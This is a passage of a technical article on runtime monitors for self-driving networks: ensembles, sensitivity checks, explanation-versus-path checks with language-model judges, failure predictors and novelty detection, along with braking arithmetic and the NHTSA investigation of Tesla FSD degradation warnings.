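|---|---|---|
| Pixel brightness | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Command | 1.3° | 0.5° |
| Command with the image 20% darker | 0.4° | 0.4° |
| Command with the image 20% brighter | 2.2° | 0.6° |
| Score | 0.9° | 0.1° |

If the scene is the same and 1.3 degrees is correct, the second command is wrong by 0.8 degrees, close to the 0.84 degrees that could take the simulated car out of its lane. Yet its score is only a ninth of the first command's, because the left pixel is now too dark for the network to respond to it, even when its brightness changes slightly. A stable command therefore shows only that nearby images produce the same command, which may be wrong for all of them. For example, a network that always steers straight scores zero on every road.

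A monitor could also raise an alarm when sensitivity is unusually low, but sensitivity may be low on an easy, straight road as well. A better check might change the image in a way that should alter the steering command by a known amount. NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 on sideways-shifted views paired with commands that steered the car back. A monitor could shift the live image in the same way and check that the command changes as expected. This would expose a network whose commands don't depend on the road, but not one that follows a tar seam, because the seam shifts with the rest of the image.

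Each altered copy requires one more pass through the network, so four copies and the original take five passes, as many as an ensemble of five networks. Making the copies can take longer than running the network. Darkening an image takes only one multiplication per pixel, but generating the synthetic fog in the Volkswagen Passat study was too slow for live use.

### When the explanation changes

Vision-language-action models also output a sentence that explains the plan, and a monitor can compare these explanations. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model, on 1,996 recorded scenes. The researchers ran the model on each scene's clean images and on eight degraded versions with noise, fog or changed brightness. Their alarm went off if the explanation for the degraded images differed from the clean one by even one word. They counted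 a failure when the path differed from the clean one by more than 5 metres.

| Condition | Paths that moved over 5 m | Recall | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Brighter | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.813 |
| Darker | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
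| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

The alarm worked best when the images were slightly degraded. Under severe noise, it missed more than a third of the changed paths, and false alarms rose from 4.1% to 27.1%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the part of the model that writes the text defaults to common phrases when the image is poor, while the path continues to depend on the damaged image. The explanation can then stay the same even when the path changes.

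Precision was at least 79% in every condition, mainly because large path changes were common. If only 1% of paths had changed that much, precision under mild noise would be about 16% at the same recall and false alarm rate.

A path can also reach the 5-metre limit with far less deviation than the multi-lane departure that the paper associates with this figure. The formula squares the distance at each of the path's 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root, so a path that is 0.625 metres off at every point reaches the limit.

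More importantly, the test measured change rather than error. Under severe noise, 71% of paths changed by more than the limit, but their average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Some of the changed paths must have been about as good as the originals. The test also counted a path as safe if the model made the same mistake on the clean and degraded images.

The alarm also needed the clean images, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't present it as a deployable monitor. They propose comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small network to predict large path changes from the explanation alone. Comparing successive frames could catch a sudden loss of vision, but in steady fog every frame is degraded and the explanation may not change. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics processor,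 which is another obstacle.

### Checking the path against the explanation

The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* needs no clean reference because it compares Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with the path from the same run. If the explanation describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, the monitor raises an alarm. A language model checks the explanation against the path's position relative to the lane, because on a bend the raw coordinates of a car keeping its lane can look like a lane change.

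This check makes sense only if the explanation is sound, and people rejected 50 of the 150 explanations they examined. Forty-three of the rejected explanations relied on something that the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. The researchers removed the unsound explanations by hand, which a car can't do, and tested the monitor on the other 100.

The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 21 of the 26 paths that didn't match their explanations and four of the 74 that did. It was less precise as a safety alarm, flagging seven of the nine unsafe plans but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Many mismatches were harmless, and the two unsafe plans it missed matched their explanations. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, it flagged seven.

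The model makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but one judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per check. Another, Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of text, took 0.10 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. With a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the precision for mismatches from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

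### Training a second network to predict failure

A more direct approach is to train a second network to recognise when the driving network is likely to be wrong. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) describe such a predictor for PilotNet in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, and propose it as an alternative that needs less computation than 128 dropout passes. Running PilotNet on recorded images gives a saliency map and a steering error for each image. The second network then learns to predict the error from the map. It needs only the map as input, so it can run in the car, where the correct command is unknown.

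Xiong and colleagues built a similar monitor for planners, called RiskMonitor, which outputs a probability of collision. They kept the planner fixed, ran it on 700 recorded scenes and labelled each plan as safe or a collision, using the same one-metre limit as in their ensemble tests. One version of RiskMonitor uses only the planner's internal features for the planned path and for each road user. Another also uses the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

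Collisions are rare in such recordings, so a network trained on them can do well by almost always predicting "safe". The team therefore trained four copies, each on all the collisions and a quarter of the safe plans, and averaged their outputs.

The table compares RiskMonitor with three simpler methods. The dropout score is the spread of the planned end points. The density method places a bell curve around each predicted position of a road user and computes how much of the curve's probability falls inside the car's outline. The overlap rule checks whether the planned path comes within a metre of any predicted path. Precision is measured at a threshold that catches half the collisions.

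| Monitor | AUROC, UniAD | AUROC, VAD | Precision, UniAD | Precision, VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.64 | not tested | 13% | not tested |
| Density | 0.76 | 0.71 | 19% | 16% |
| Overlap rule | 0.79 | 0.72 | 58% | 28% |
| RiskMonitor, internal features only | 0.82 | 0.85 | 34% | 35% |
| RiskMonitor with distances | 0.90 | 0.91 | 63% | 47% |

The version with distances clearly beat density on both planners and clearly beat dropout on UniAD. In simulated dangerous encounters with UniAD, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the overlap rule and 0.78 for density. Its lead over the overlap rule could be due to chance, as the test had only 14 scenes.

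The false alarm rate is still far too high for a car. With one false alarm every two minutes, the version with distances caught between 34% and 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. Allowing one false alarm every 30 seconds raised this to between 71% and 84%. The team couldn't test a limit of one false alarm per hour because the recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

RiskMonitor also depends on what the planner detects. In 11% to 21% of the collisions, the planner had not detected the other object. With UniAD and a false alarm rate of 10%, the version with distances caught 79% of collisions with detected objects but 18% of those with undetected ones. With VAD, it caught about the same share of both. UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks, so RiskMonitor has no distance to an object that UniAD missed.

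A failure predictor learns only from the failures in its training data. Here, those failures came from recordings that the driving network had also trained on, so they may be rarer and milder than failures on new roads. Xiong and colleagues also found that the internal features contain information specific to particular recordings, so a monitor that uses them may do worse on unfamiliar routes.

### Do internal features help?

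RiskMonitor improved greatly when it received distances as well as internal features, so it may not have needed the features at all. The September 2026 audit of latent-space monitors tested this possibility on VAD. It counted a path as a failure if it differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds. One small network predicted failures from 512 internal features. Another used 24 numbers that are available without access to the planner's internals: nine for the car's own state, such as its motion, three for the driving command (left, right or straight), and 12 for the six points of the planned path. A third used both sets of inputs.

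| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.868 |
| Vehicle state, command and planned path | 0.924 |
| All of these | 0.917 |

Any gain from adding the internal features was too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that VAD computes its path from those features, so the path already contains much of their information about its errors. The 512 extra inputs also give a small network more chances to learn patterns that hold only in the training data. Using the features only to correct the simpler monitor's mistakes didn't help either. A more powerful network might still extract something useful from them.

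Speed probably explains much of the simpler monitor's success. If a planner misjudges the car's speed by 10%, the average distance between the two paths is about 0.9 metres at 5 metres per second but 2.6 metres at 15. The same relative error therefore counts as a failure only at the higher speed. Errors in distance travelled were much more common than sideways errors. After three seconds, 79% of paths were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, and 32% were more than a metre to one side.

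Since the planned path helps define this kind of failure, a monitor that uses the path has an advantage. The researchers therefore also tried to predict contact with the road's edge, whose position was not an input to the simpler monitor. The simpler monitor scored 0.818, compared with 0.780 for the internal features and 0.802 for both together. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, the simpler monitor and the internal features both scored about 0.70.

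Xiong's monitor did much better on VAD at a nearly identical task, scoring 0.91. An obvious reason is that it used the distances to other road users, which the simpler monitor in the audit did not receive. The distances can't be the whole reason, because the version with internal features alone scored 0.85. The labels and training methods also differed. Xiong and colleagues did not test a learned monitor that used the distances without the features, so their results don't show that the features are necessary.

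The audit also shows that a monitor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising the type of road. When failure was defined as heading more than 10 degrees away from the human's direction, the command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. Monitors with more information scored up to 0.925, but within sharp turns all of them performed close to chance. A monitor that mostly recognises turns would sound an alarm at every bend, without identifying the bends where the car was about to go wrong.

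For a steering network, the equivalent simple monitor would use the car's speed, the current steering command and the last few commands. Grewal and colleagues showed that ensembles beat SelfOracle, but SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so this doesn't show whether an ensemble would beat the simple monitor. A single steering angle reveals much less than a planned path, so internal signals may well matter more for a steering network. To test this, engineers would have to train the simple monitor first, then add the uncertainty score and check, separately on straights and bends, whether the combined monitor predicts more failures.

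### Access, cost and coverage

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors by the problem they address. Some check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, such as permitted weather. Others look for inputs unlike the training data, or for inputs on which the network fails even if they look ordinary. The framework comes from work on detecting runways from aircraft, but the same division applies to cars. SelfOracle can detect an unfamiliar snowstorm but cannot detect when the network misreads a familiar bend, so these monitors are better used together than as substitutes for one another.

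In the table, the times for SelfOracle and ThirdEye come from Grewal and colleagues' desktop tests.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost while driving | Failures it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image novelty (SelfOracle) | Camera images only | 12.8 ms per image | Those in unfamiliar weather, light or surroundings |
| Attention maps (ThirdEye) | Inside of the network | About 105 times as long as ensembles | Those in which unusual regions influence the steering |
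| Commands on altered images | Ability to run the network on chosen images | One extra pass per copy, plus making the copies | Those in which small image changes move the command |
| Path compared with explanation | Both outputs and a lane map | 0.1 to 30 s per plan | Those in which the path contradicts a sound explanation |
| Learned from internal features | Inside of the planner and labelled failures | One small extra network | Those similar to the training failures |
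| Learned from vehicle state, command and path | Planner's outputs and labelled failures | One small extra network | Those similar to the training failures, if speed or path shape gives them away |

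## Unsafe predictions made with high confidence

A runtime monitor misses every wrong steering command that comes with a normal score. In Grewal and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five networks missed 30% of the failures in moderate weather when it had to predict them three seconds ahead. Some of those scores may have risen too late. In other cases the score may never rise, and lowering the threshold would then mostly add false alarms.

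### When all the networks make the same mistake

Suppose a bright strip of old paint leads out of the lane to the right. In the recordings used to train five networks, the brightest line was nearly always the lane marking, so all five follow the strip. They predict 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.0 and 8.0 degrees when the correct angle is 0. The standard deviation is 0.06 degrees, less than half the 0.14 degrees that counted as agreement in the earlier ensemble example. With an 8-degree error, the simulated car from the fog tests would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

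For any ensemble, the average squared error of the members splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y)^2=(\bar y-y)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2$$

Here that is 64.004 = 64 + 0.004. The monitor can compute only the 0.004, because the other two terms require the correct angle y. Adding more networks of the same kind improves the estimate of the 0.004 but gives no information about the 64.

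Separately built networks often fail on the same images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting parameters, and their errors still had a correlation close to 0.60. If two networks each err on a share p of images and their errors have correlation ρ, both err on a share

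$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two networks are each wrong on p = 1% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of images. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both are wrong on about 0.6%, or 60 times as many.

This probably overstates the problem for a steering monitor, since two networks can both be wrong and still disagree. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) distinguishes identical from non-identical failures. It also reports that, in experiments on diverse systems, using a pair cut the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average, even though the failures were correlated.

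The best remedy within the ensemble is to make its members differ in more than their random starting parameters. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to do this with special loss functions, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) had more success with models trained for different objectives on different large datasets. These models made uncorrelated errors. For steering, one network could imitate drivers while another learned to locate lane boundaries.

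Engineers can estimate the remaining risk from labelled recordings. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for groups of object detectors and tests them in CARLA with different models and cameras. Coverage is roughly the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bike and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule lies between these values, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. For steering, coverage would be the share of images on which at least one network is within a tolerance of the correct angle.

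### When the score does not rise in unfamiliar conditions

The networks in an ensemble can all stop responding to the same input, so they can agree even where their training data no longer constrain them. The usual argument for ensembles is that the networks behave differently there. For example, five versions of the two-pixel network, δ = a max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + x₂, with a = 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, predict between 1.2 and 1.4 degrees when both pixels are at 0.5. If the left pixel darkens to 0.3 at dusk, the first term becomes zero in all five networks and each predicts exactly 0.5 degrees. The spread falls to zero, even if no training image was that dark. A direct check of the image's brightness, in the spirit of Tesla's visibility warnings, would detect the darkening that the ensemble misses.

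*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the standard reference on this problem, tested dropout, ensembles and other methods on classification tasks, including images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. As the distortion grew, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates deteriorated for every method. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Using ordinary images to adjust a single network's probabilities worked for mild distortions but not for strong ones. When networks trained to read handwritten digits were given images that contained no digits, most methods produced highly confident predictions.

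Later studies questioned whether disagreement is what makes ensembles useful. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as expected. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the networks disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five image classifiers on nine unfamiliar image collections. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks in an ensemble, detected the unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the entropy of a single network and 0.88 for the entropy of the whole ensemble. Their explanation also applies to steering networks that assign probabilities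 to bins of angles. If fog makes every network spread its probability over many bins, the networks cannot disagree strongly, so mutual information stays low while entropy rises. A monitor for such a network should therefore track entropy as well. An ordinary steering network outputs only an angle, so its ensemble provides no signal comparable to entropy unless the networks also predict a variance.

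Results are mixed for networks that predict numbers, as steering networks do. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) found that common methods, including conformal prediction, became highly overconfident in many realistic tests. By contrast, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that epistemic uncertainty rose on shifted tabular data, most of all for a deep ensemble.

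An uncertainty score can also rise on unfamiliar inputs but still understate the error. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable. The spread of their predictions grew with distance from the training data (rank correlation 0.73), but the intervals based on that spread were still too narrow for the most unfamiliar cases. Similarly, as fog thickens, the spread of a steering ensemble's predictions might double while its error grows tenfold.

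Some evidence from road scenes is more encouraging. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a group of object detectors that disagreed strongly in simulated rain. At the stopping distance of 25.55 metres, their confidence was about 0.05, and it reached the required 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres. The group mixed several detector designs, which may have helped.

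Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested networks on cropped images of road users. They found that in rain, dropout worked best in the layers that respond to simple features, while in fog it worked best in the last layers. A dropout monitor tuned only in rain may therefore perform poorly in fog. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which models became more confident as the distortion got worse.

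The best remedy is to record the conditions that matter, train on some of the recordings and use the rest to check that the score rises with the error. Larger networks need a new check because the good results for ensembles of DAVE-2 may not carry over to large planners. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) replaced each member of an ensemble with the average of several networks. These averages differed less from one another, and the ensemble became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The paper suggests that a wide network behaves somewhat like such an average.

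Better training can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement between networks can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, because they all converge on the same hedged prediction. The proof covers models trained across many tasks, not a steering network trained on one set of recordings.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

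Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch rather than by how well they detect unfamiliar images. They first object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but no step marked where the images became unfamiliar. They also object that a network can handle unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones, as the fog drives partly illustrated.

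To measure the gap, they simulated a perfect detector in 54 tests with image classifiers. It flagged every image from outside the familiar test set and no others. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the classifier could only get wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, and it did worse on altered images.

The gap could be much wider on the road because unfamiliar images are rarer there than in these tests. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on half of those and on 1% of the familiar frames. A perfect novelty detector would catch only about a third of the errors, and half of its alarms would be false.

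Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, accept that errors can occur on familiar data, but argue that a car needs to detect when it has left the conditions engineers designed it for, because its safety case covers only those conditions. This applies even if the network still steers adequately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many supposed novelty detectors do not reliably detect novelty, because they measure unusual internal features or low confidence instead.

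Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, later tested both kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their novelty monitor checks four simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges. Their error monitor compares the network's internal features for each detected runway with those of earlier correct detections. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of all images that each monitor flagged, followed by the share of the network's errors that it flagged.

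| Images | Network wrong | Novelty monitor: all / errors | Error monitor: all / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

A monitor that flagged images at random would have the same two percentages in each cell. Within each condition, the novelty monitor did barely better than chance, which strongly supports the 2022 argument. But it flagged every image with heavy noise, where the network was nearly always wrong. The error monitor was more selective on ordinary images and in fog, but it missed 94% of the errors under heavy noise. It examines only detected runways, so it probably can't flag a missed one.

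Combining the monitors catches more errors but also rejects many correct predictions. With a third monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the combination caught 48% of the errors on ordinary images and rejected correct predictions on 31% of all images.

A better error monitor could check whether the features that normally support a prediction are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting a confident prediction when those features are missing. In a steering network, this check could catch a command produced while the lane-edge features are inactive, but not one based on a strip of paint that activates the same features.

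Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting a monitor of normal behaviour only to the training images that the network gets right. This raised the recall of one monitor from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. For testing, *Fail2Drive* (2026) offers pairs of simulated routes that have the same location and traffic and differ only in the unfamiliar element. Researchers can use these pairs to check whether an alarm marks a change that harms the driving or one that the network handles.

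### Small errors that add up

Guérin and colleagues define an error for a single image. This definition works less well for steering, where errors that would not matter alone can add up. In the fog example, an error of 0.84 degrees has to last 1.85 seconds before the car leaves its lane. At five commands a second, that is about nine slightly wrong commands.

The car's position gives little early warning, because the drift grows with the square of time. One second before the car leaves the lane, it is only about 14 centimetres off course. The camera image has hardly changed, so there is no obvious reason for an ensemble's predictions to start diverging.

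Averaging the uncertainty score over several frames can reveal a small, sustained rise. In the earlier Gamma example, normal scores average 0.038 and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 0.065, so a score that rises to 0.050 and stays there never triggers an alarm. The average of ten independent scores varies much less, so its 1% threshold is only about 0.046, and the same rise triggers an alarm at its seventh frame. Successive frames are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A monitor can use both the average and the maximum, each with its own threshold, to catch brief spikes as well.

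*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* similarly looks for runs of consecutive unfamiliar observations instead of judging each one separately. Averaging does not help, however, if all the networks share a steady bias and the score stays flat. The car then needs a separate measurement of both its position and its direction in the lane, because the Volkswagen Passat's collision under the high-pass filter showed that distance alone is not enough.

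### Forks and other choices

At a fork, more than one steering angle can be correct. Suppose the left branch requires −8 degrees, the right branch requires +8, and a barrier stands between them. If drivers in the training data took each branch equally often, networks trained with squared error learn the average. They all predict about 0 degrees, which steers the car at the barrier, and a monitor that uses only the disagreement between networks raises no alarm. A network that also predicts its variance would output a standard deviation of about 8 degrees, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

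Networks that choose one branch cause the opposite problem. If two of five networks predict −8 degrees and the other three predict +8, the standard deviation is 7.8 degrees and the monitor raises an alarm, even though each command is safe. Steering by their average of 1.6 degrees would be unsafe.

One remedy is to group the commands by branch, choose a group and measure the spread within it. The car must also keep to its choice, because switching between −8 and +8 on successive frames would steer it straight ahead even though each command is valid. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses an entropy score designed to allow for several valid actions, and contrasts it with an earlier method that tends to give high uncertainty when the robot has to choose between them.

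*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also suggests using entropy to measure uncertainty for planners whose speed predictions have several peaks. With steering bins, an even split between −8 and +8 degrees has an entropy of 0.69, while an even spread over nine neighbouring bins around zero has an entropy of 2.2. The split therefore counts as more certain, which is appropriate only if both paths are open.

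A route instruction determines which branch to take if it arrives early enough. The planner in that study receives only the next point on its route. A route instruction doesn't help the car choose which side to pass debris on when it could use either.

### Where the car needs an independent check

Better training can help only if the image contains enough information to determine the right steering command, and a better threshold helps only if the score changes before the failure. When neither condition holds, the car needs another source of information.

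| Reason for the missed alarm | What better data, models or thresholds can reduce | What needs an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | Errors due to a common dataset or design | False lane lines that fool every camera network, checked against a map |
| Normal score in changed conditions | Errors in weather and light that engineers can record | Road edges that the camera cannot detect, measured by another sensor |
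| Familiar image, wrong command | Errors similar to labelled ones | Rare errors with no recorded example |
| Slow drift | Failures with a small, lasting rise in the score | A steady bias with a flat score, revealed by the measured lane position |
| Several valid paths | Averaging between branches | The intended branch, supplied by the route plan |

Errors from extra sensors are not fully independent either. Gottschalk and colleagues used different views of three-dimensional digits to imitate different sensors. This lowered the correlation between errors more than separate training did, but the errors were still not independent.

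Ferreira and colleagues add that a backup sensor can replace a faulty camera but does not help with a familiar object in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck. A laser scanner could still detect that something blocks the road without recognising it, but this would cause needless braking, because a simple distance measurement does not show which objects require a full stop.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) notes that a vehicle hidden from view may cause no disagreement in an ensemble that predicts only what the car can observe. A laser scanner on the same car could not detect the hidden vehicle either, so the car has to slow down wherever it cannot see far enough to stop, regardless of its uncertainty score. Deliberate changes to the camera image may also make an uncertainty score misleading.

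## What the car does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car or its driver can still act on it. At 30 mph, a lead time of three seconds corresponds to about 40 metres of road. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 13 of those metres and gentle braking about 30. What remains sets the longest delay the car can afford before it starts to brake:

$$t_{\text{delay}}=T-\frac{v}{2a}$$

Here T is the lead time, v the speed and a the deceleration. The table shows the delay for three kinds of braking.

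| Speed and lead time | Hard, dry road (7 m/s²) | Hard, wet road (4 m/s²) | Gentle (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, 3 seconds | 2.0 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 30 mph, 2 seconds | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | Cannot stop in time |
| 60 mph, 3 seconds | 1.1 s | Cannot stop in time | Cannot stop in time |

Average takeover times in experiments are typically two to three seconds, and much longer for drivers who were reading or using a phone. Most drivers would therefore be too late to stop the car, even in the most favourable case in the table. They can often correct the steering instead, which needs less road, but they first have to see what is wrong. The two-second row matters because the ensembles in Grewal's study were much more reliable two seconds ahead than three.

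Each possible response also depends on something that still works when the steering network has failed:

| Response | What must still work |
|---|---|
| Warn the driver | An attentive driver who can see the road |
| Slow down | Steering that recovers, or a driver who uses the extra time |
| Stop | The brakes, and following traffic that can avoid the car |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A second route from sensors to steering that copes with the same conditions |
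| Adapt the model | Internal features that still contain enough information for a better plan |

### Warning the driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras are impaired, for example by glare or dust, and then warn the driver.

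The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

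In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in which the warning was missing or late and FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the warning system judges visibility from the same camera images that FSD uses to drive, glare could disable both the driving and the alarm.

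According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It would probably have made no difference in the other six. A second document with the same title, in which NHTSA closed the first phase of the investigation, also records Tesla's public statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Newsday reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the update.

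In its broader defence of FSD, Tesla cites overall crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. An overall rate doesn't show how the cars perform in glare or fog. The nine crashes don't give a failure rate for the warnings either, because a timely warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher.

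In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence on whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts drivers in time. According to Electrek (2026), one question concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss a silent alert and lose lead time, even if the system detects the problem promptly. The investigation still appears to be open as of early December 2026. The latest public document seems to be the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), in which NHTSA gave Tesla more time on 6 August for some of its answers.

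These public documents do not show that Tesla's system is an ensemble or a dropout monitor, or explain how it measures degradation. The case is evidence that warnings can come too late on real roads, but it doesn't test the uncertainty scores from the simulator studies.

### Slowing down

Slowing down gains time but does not correct the steering. In the drift formula from the fog example, vT is simply the distance x that the car covers, so the sideways drift is

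$$y=\frac{x^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

and the speed drops out. A constant error of 0.84 degrees takes the simulated car out of its lane after about 16.5 metres, whether it gets there in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph or in 3.7 seconds at 10 mph. The driver can use the extra time to take the wheel. The network also processes more images per metre, and one of them may put it right. If it makes the same mistake in every frame, the slower car leaves the lane at the same place, though with a quarter of the energy.

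Manchingal and colleagues tied speed to uncertainty in their racing car. Their seven-class track classifier does not steer. Other software locates the cones along the track, plans a path and requests a speed, and the classifier's entropy can only reduce that speed:

| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
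| 2.6 and above | Throttle cut completely |

Seven equally likely classes have an entropy of 2.81 bits, so the car keeps its full speed until the classifier is fairly close to guessing at random. On a regular course, the car drove at nearly the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed in tighter sections, at times almost to a standstill. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove slowly for long stretches.

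The rule can also slow the car less for a worse mistake. Based on the network's average entropy for each mistake, confusing a hard right with a medium right would cut the speed to 60%, while confusing it with an easy left would cut it only to 80%. The study does not compare how often the car left the track with and without the rule, so the safety benefit is still a plausible guess.

*AutoAgent0* does report such a comparison for a planner, on 160 simulated routes. With a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's path scores showed high uncertainty, the share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 46.3%. The drop was larger on the half of the routes that contained something unfamiliar (from 52.5% to 32.5%), where an uncertainty monitor should be most useful. The average driving score, which gives partial credit, hardly changed.

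Other triggers also had this problem. A rule that braked when the car was too close to others lowered the success rate to 55.6%, and a controller that adjusted the speed along the planned path lowered it to 48.8%. In one run with that controller, the car braked for an obstacle and then stood still until time ran out. The car drove each route only once with each method, but the drops are so large that chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

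The uncertainty monitor also failed to act when it should have. It acted only after three high scores in a row, a common way to filter out false alarms. In one encounter with a pedestrian in the lane, the scores did not stay high that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. The safe-distance rule and the speed controller both avoided that collision without relying on the planner's uncertainty.

### Stopping in the lane

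A prompt stop can keep the car in its lane even if the steering never recovers, whereas slowing down cannot. Hard braking from 20 mph takes 5.7 metres. With a steady error of 0.84 degrees, the simulated car has about 1.2 seconds to start braking after the error begins. An error of 2 degrees takes the car out of its lane after 10.7 metres, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds to start braking, and only an automatic response is that fast.

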